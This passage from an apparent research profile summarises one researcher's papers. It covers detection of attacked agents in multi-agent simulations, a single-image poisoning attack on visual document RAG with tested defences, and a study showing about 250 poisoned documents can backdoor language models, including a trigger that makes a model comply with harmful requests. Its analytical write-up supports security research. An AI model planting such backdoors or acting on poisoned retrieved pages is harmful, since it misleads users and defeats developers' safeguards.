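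The new simulations were Multiwalker (five walking robots that carry a package), a version of Tag with continuous actions, World Comm (a larger chase with four pursuers) and Pistonball (ten pistons that push a ball). The table gives the team's average reward, with the detection score in brackets.

| Simulation | No attack | Attack trained for damage | Random actions | Attack trained to evade detection |
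|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiwalker | −12.7 | −107.6 (0.996) | −75.6 (0.995) | −96.9 (0.929) |
| Tag | 101.8 | 64.9 (0.993) | 68.1 (0.843) | 65.1 (0.988) |
| World Comm | 37.6 | 26.7 (0.995) | 30.4 (0.677) | 27.8 (0.992) |
| Pistonball | 228.6 | 83.1 (0.999) | 202.1 (0.997) | 95.5 (0.907) |

The detector was nearly perfect against the most damaging attack in every simulation. The 2023 method, adapted by cutting the actions into steps, scored between 0.758 and 0.972 against the same attack. The new detector also worked when two agents were attacked at once, scoring at least 0.98 in the two simulations where Kazari and colleagues tried this. They did not test more than two compromised agents.

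Kazari and colleagues conclude that only attacks with very little impact can escape detection, but their own figures don't fully support this. In World Comm, random actions did about two-thirds as much damage to the team as the most damaging attack, yet the detector scored only 0.677 against them. In Multiwalker, small changes to the victim's normal actions did about a third of the maximum damage, and the detector scored 0.674. In Multiwalker and Pistonball, the attacker who knew the detector kept about nine-tenths of the damage while lowering the score to between 0.90 and 0.93, which is still good detection.

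The results also depend on the allowance $b$, which the researchers set separately for each simulation. In Multiwalker, raising it from 0.5 to 1 cut the score against random actions from 0.99 to 0.55. An operator would have to choose the value without knowing what attack to expect.

Detecting an attack helps only if the team can respond to it. In an October 2025 talk, *From Pixels to Policies*, Dán gave early figures for a team that does both. It won 36% of its games, compared with 35% for the best rival method and none for an undefended team. An "oracle", presumably a team that is told which agent is compromised, won 75%.

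## Research on AI security at the Alan Turing Institute, 2024–2026

After his work on compromised agents, Shereen turned to software flaws and to poisoned data in language systems. All three papers that list him at the Turing also list Chris Hicks and Vasilios Mavroudis. The two lead the institute's AI for Cyber Defence research centre, according to the notes to a Turing podcast episode, *To what extent can a computer network be actively managed and defended*. According to Hicks's profile at the Alan Turing Institute, the centre aims to build autonomous agents that protect digital systems, mainly with reinforcement learning and large language models. Mavroudis studies how advanced AI changes what attackers can do, and leads the cyber-offence section of the International AI Safety Report, according to GovAI's *Vasilios Mavroudis*.

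The centre seems to be linked to the UK's Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) through the institute's Defence and National Security team. LASR (2024) announced the laboratory that November as a partnership between the government, the Turing, two universities and the innovation company Plexal. The Turing takes part through its defence and security programme, according to LASR's *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth*. In an August 2026 job advertisement, the institute says the same team is building on the centre's successes in a new programme to protect infrastructure such as energy and water systems.

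The earliest of Shereen's three Turing papers, *SoK* (Shereen, Ristea and colleagues, 2024), reviews the literature on automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find security flaws in other software. (SoK, for "systematization of knowledge", is a standard label for such surveys in computer security.) It starts from the problem that flaws keep turning up in finished programs and developers need to find them earlier. Its main criticism is that the field's methods are still hard to apply in practice, the "applicability gap" of the full title. The review is dated December 2024 and lists a Turing email address for Shereen, so he had probably moved to London by then.

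### Poisoning a collection of page images

*One Pic is All it Takes* is Shereen's main first-author paper on AI. He and his colleagues posted the third version in November 2025 and published the paper in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and Dstl, the Ministry of Defence's research agency, helped fund it.

The paper concerns visual document retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a newer form of RAG. Most systems that answer questions from PDF files extract the text first, which loses much of what is in the charts and tables. Visual document RAG keeps a screenshot of each page instead. An embedding model turns every page image, and later the user's question, into vectors (lists of numbers), so that the question is close to the pages that could answer it. A retriever picks the $k$ closest pages, and a vision language model,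 which can read both images and text, writes an answer from them.

An attacker who adds a malicious page has to meet two conditions. The retriever must pick the page for the questions that the attacker cares about, and the page must then make the model give the answer that the attacker wants. In the white-box attack, Shereen and colleagues started from an ordinary page and adjusted its pixels to reduce a combined loss,

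$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_R \mathcal{L}_R + \lambda_G \mathcal{L}_G.$$

The retrieval loss $\mathcal{L}_R$ falls as the image gets closer to the target questions and further from all others. The generation loss $\mathcal{L}_G$ falls as the model's answers to the target questions get closer to the attacker's text and its answers to other questions stay correct. The weights $\lambda_R$ and $\lambda_G$ balance the two losses, because changing a pixel to lower one can raise the other. The finished image looks almost identical to the original page.

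They tried this with two aims. A targeted attack plants a false answer to one or a few questions and leaves the rest of the system working normally. It suits someone who wants to spread disinformation on a single topic. A universal attack is meant to make the system answer every question with the same refusal, putting it out of service.

The tests used two public collections. One has 1,000 page images and 100 questions about artificial intelligence, and the other has 1,538 images and 52 questions about restaurant companies' environmental and social reports. The researchers combined three embedding models with three small vision language models (SmolVLM, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and InternVL3-2B). The embedding models were CLIP, a general-purpose model from 2021 that is still very widely used, and ColPali and GME, recent models whose training included document search.

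The table shows how often the retriever picked the malicious image in the white-box attacks on the first collection. The ranges cover the three vision language models.

| Embedding model | Right page ranked first, no attack | One-question attack: ranked first | One-question attack: in top five | Universal attack: ranked first | Universal attack: in top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 21% | 100% | 100% | 90–98% | 99–100% |
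| ColPali | 67% | 40–60% | 80–100% | 0% | 5–6% |
| GME | 58% | 60–80% | 100% | 0% | 13–19% |

The one-question figures are coarse because each comes from five attempts with different starting pages, so 60% means three successes. On the second collection, the retriever ranked the malicious image first in every one-question attack, whichever models were used.

Shereen and colleagues measured the second condition separately by giving the malicious image directly to the vision language model and scoring how similar its answer was to the attacker's, with 1 for a word-for-word match. In the one-question attack, the average score was at least 0.89 with CLIP and GME, and between 0.55 and 0.80 with ColPali. The universal image also changed answers very reliably when the model received it, but with ColPali and GME the model would seldom receive it.

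The universal attack is effective only against CLIP, which is a weak choice for document search. Even without an attack, CLIP ranked the right page first for only about one question in five. The targeted attack is more serious because it also works against the newer embedding models, but it weakens as the number of targeted questions grows. When the attacker targeted five related questions at once, the image ranked first for 80–88% of them with CLIP and for only 12–24% with the other two models.

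The researchers attribute the difference to a "modality gap" in CLIP. Its vectors for questions form one cluster and its vectors for images form another, so an image that moves into the question cluster is close to every question. ColPali and GME mix the two kinds of vectors, so no single position is close to every question. ColPali's way of measuring similarity also helps it resist the attack. When the researchers replaced it with a simple average, the universal image ranked first for 25% of questions instead of none.

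### Attacks without access to the model, and defences

The black-box results are much weaker. Images built against one set of models did not transfer to a completely different set, and the retriever never ranked them in the top five. Building an image against several models at once helped only if the target's own models were among them.

Asking a commercial image generator for a suitable picture worked better. In the one-question attack, the retriever ranked Gemini 2.5 Flash's images first 60–100% of the time. But the resulting answers scored only 0.40 to 0.55 for similarity to the attacker's text, about the same as the 0.46 for images that had failed to transfer, so most of the Gemini images probably had little effect on the answer. GPT-5's images changed the answers more, but the retriever ranked them first only 20–40% of the time. A few images both ranked first and changed the answer.

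This test was also not fully black-box, because the sample request in the paper's appendix names the document collection, the embedding model and the vision language model, details an outsider might not know.

The paper calls the targeted black-box attacks "not effective" when discussing the experiments, but counts them as successful in its conclusion. "Occasionally successful" would fit the figures better. In the universal case, black-box attacks largely failed. Images from the commercial generators, and images built against entirely different models, did not reach the top five for any question. The partial successes came when the attacker had used the target's own embedding model, mainly CLIP, to build the image.

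Shereen and colleagues tested three defences, all against white-box attacks, and conclude that none is effective. Their figures are more encouraging for defenders than that:

- Retrieving five pages instead of one stopped attacks built for a single page. An attacker who planned for five pages got past this with CLIP, but the attack still had almost no effect with ColPali or GME. They ran this test with only one of the vision language models.
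- A second vision language model can act as a judge, checking whether the pages and the answer fit the question. Qwen and InternVL rejected nearly all the attacks in this role, though SmolVLM often let them through. An attacker who trained the image to fool a particular judge usually succeeded, but the trick did not carry over to other judges. A judge that the attacker cannot identify may therefore be quite a good defence.
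- Rewording each question before the search made little difference to retrieval, except that the one-question attack on ColPali dropped from 60% to 20%.

They also concede that a majority vote could easily catch the attack. With this defence, the system writes a separate answer from each retrieved page and keeps what most of the answers agree on, so one bad page is outvoted. But this slows the system and can make its normal answers worse. It is also unclear whether the attack survives ordinary image compression, which could disturb the carefully chosen pixels. They did not attack very large or proprietary models, but they expect larger ones to be vulnerable too, because models from 256 million to 4 billion parameters behaved similarly.

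Attacks with a single poisoned item already existed. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonedEye*, manipulated a system that retrieves images and text by adding one sample, and Chang, Li and colleagues, in *One Shot Dominance*, did so with one document in a text-only system. Shereen and colleagues added the case where every item is a page image, so the attacker cannot simply write the target question into accompanying text.

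### Poisoning the training data

The near-constant poisoning study examines an earlier point of attack, the text a model learns from. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes. They trained each size on about 20 tokens, or word fragments, per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smallest sizes, with 600 million and 2 billion parameters, on half and twice that amount, making eight set-ups in all. For each set-up, they trained three models with 100 poisoned documents, three with 250 and three with 500.

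A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain

$$250 \times 1{,}680 = 420{,}000 \text{ tokens}.$$

The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on 260 billion tokens, so poisoned documents made up about 0.00016% of its training data, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest model. An earlier experiment had assumed that the attacker controls 0.1% of the data, which for the largest model would mean about 155,000 documents of the same length.

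Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is high for text that is hard to predict, such as gibberish. They counted the backdoor as working if perplexity rose by 50 after the trigger, and every set-up with 250 or 500 documents ended above 200. Since 100 documents were too few, the minimum for this backdoor is between 100 and 250.

They then checked whether the pattern holds for another backdoor, which switches a model's output from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from the halfway point. Again, the number of poisoned samples mattered far more than their share of the data. Poisoned samples were less effective when many fell in the same training batch, possibly because the model then made fewer separate updates on poisoned data.

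The same held for fine-tuning. The researchers planted the harmful-request backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and its success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the dataset grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. One poisoned model complied with 96% of harmful requests when the trigger was present and refused all of them when it was absent. The researchers needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to push the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo past 80% success, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

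The "near-constant" number still varies. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number needed for 80% success ranged from 20 to 90 depending on the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model. The curves the researchers fitted to the fine-tuning results also rise with dataset size, but extremely slowly, as the logarithm of the logarithm of that size.

### How long the backdoors last

Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors. In Pythia, the attack success rate fell slowly over at least 1,700 more training steps, and how quickly it fell depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned examples. In Llama, when all the poisoned examples came at the start of fine-tuning, enough harmless examples afterwards brought the success rate close to zero.

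An appendix describes an experiment simulating the later stage in which developers train a model to behave well. Switching to German represented misbehaviour, so the researchers trained the poisoned models to answer in English even when the question was in German. Training on 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and this kind of training nearly eliminated the backdoor in Pythia.

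These results matter for judging the danger because companies train chatbots much further before release. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they did not demonstrate an attack that survives realistic training from start to finish. They consider it unsettled whether one would, partly because other researchers have found that backdoors last better in larger models. It is also unknown whether more complex behaviour, such as an AI agent sabotaging its task only in certain situations, would require more poisoned documents. The largest model they trained from scratch had 13 billion parameters.

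Shereen and co-authors argue that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because a larger training set offers more places to plant documents while the number needed hardly changes. This seems right as long as the planted documents reach the training set. The figure of 250 includes only documents the model was trained on. If a developer's filters removed nine out of ten, an attacker would have to plant about 2,500.

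Shereen, the sixth of thirteen authors, had a limited role in the study. The contributions note credits him, Burak Hasircioglu, Carlos Mougan and Mavroudis with helping to design the experiments and to analyse and discuss the results, and with running "various experiments in the appendices". It is not clear which of these he ran.

### Public statements

Mavroudis and Hicks provided the Turing's public commentary on the study. The Independent's *ChatGPT and other AI models can be ‘poisoned’ to spew gibberish* quotes them as calling the results "surprising and concerning" and saying that an attacker could fairly easily create 250 poisoned Wikipedia articles. The attacker would also need the articles to stay online long enough for a developer to collect them, and the backdoor to survive the model's later training, which would be harder.

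The article does not quote Shereen, and he does not seem to have set out a personal view of AI risk in a talk, interview or post. The warnings in his papers are conclusions he shares with his co-authors, so they are weak evidence of his own views on the dangers of AI more broadly.
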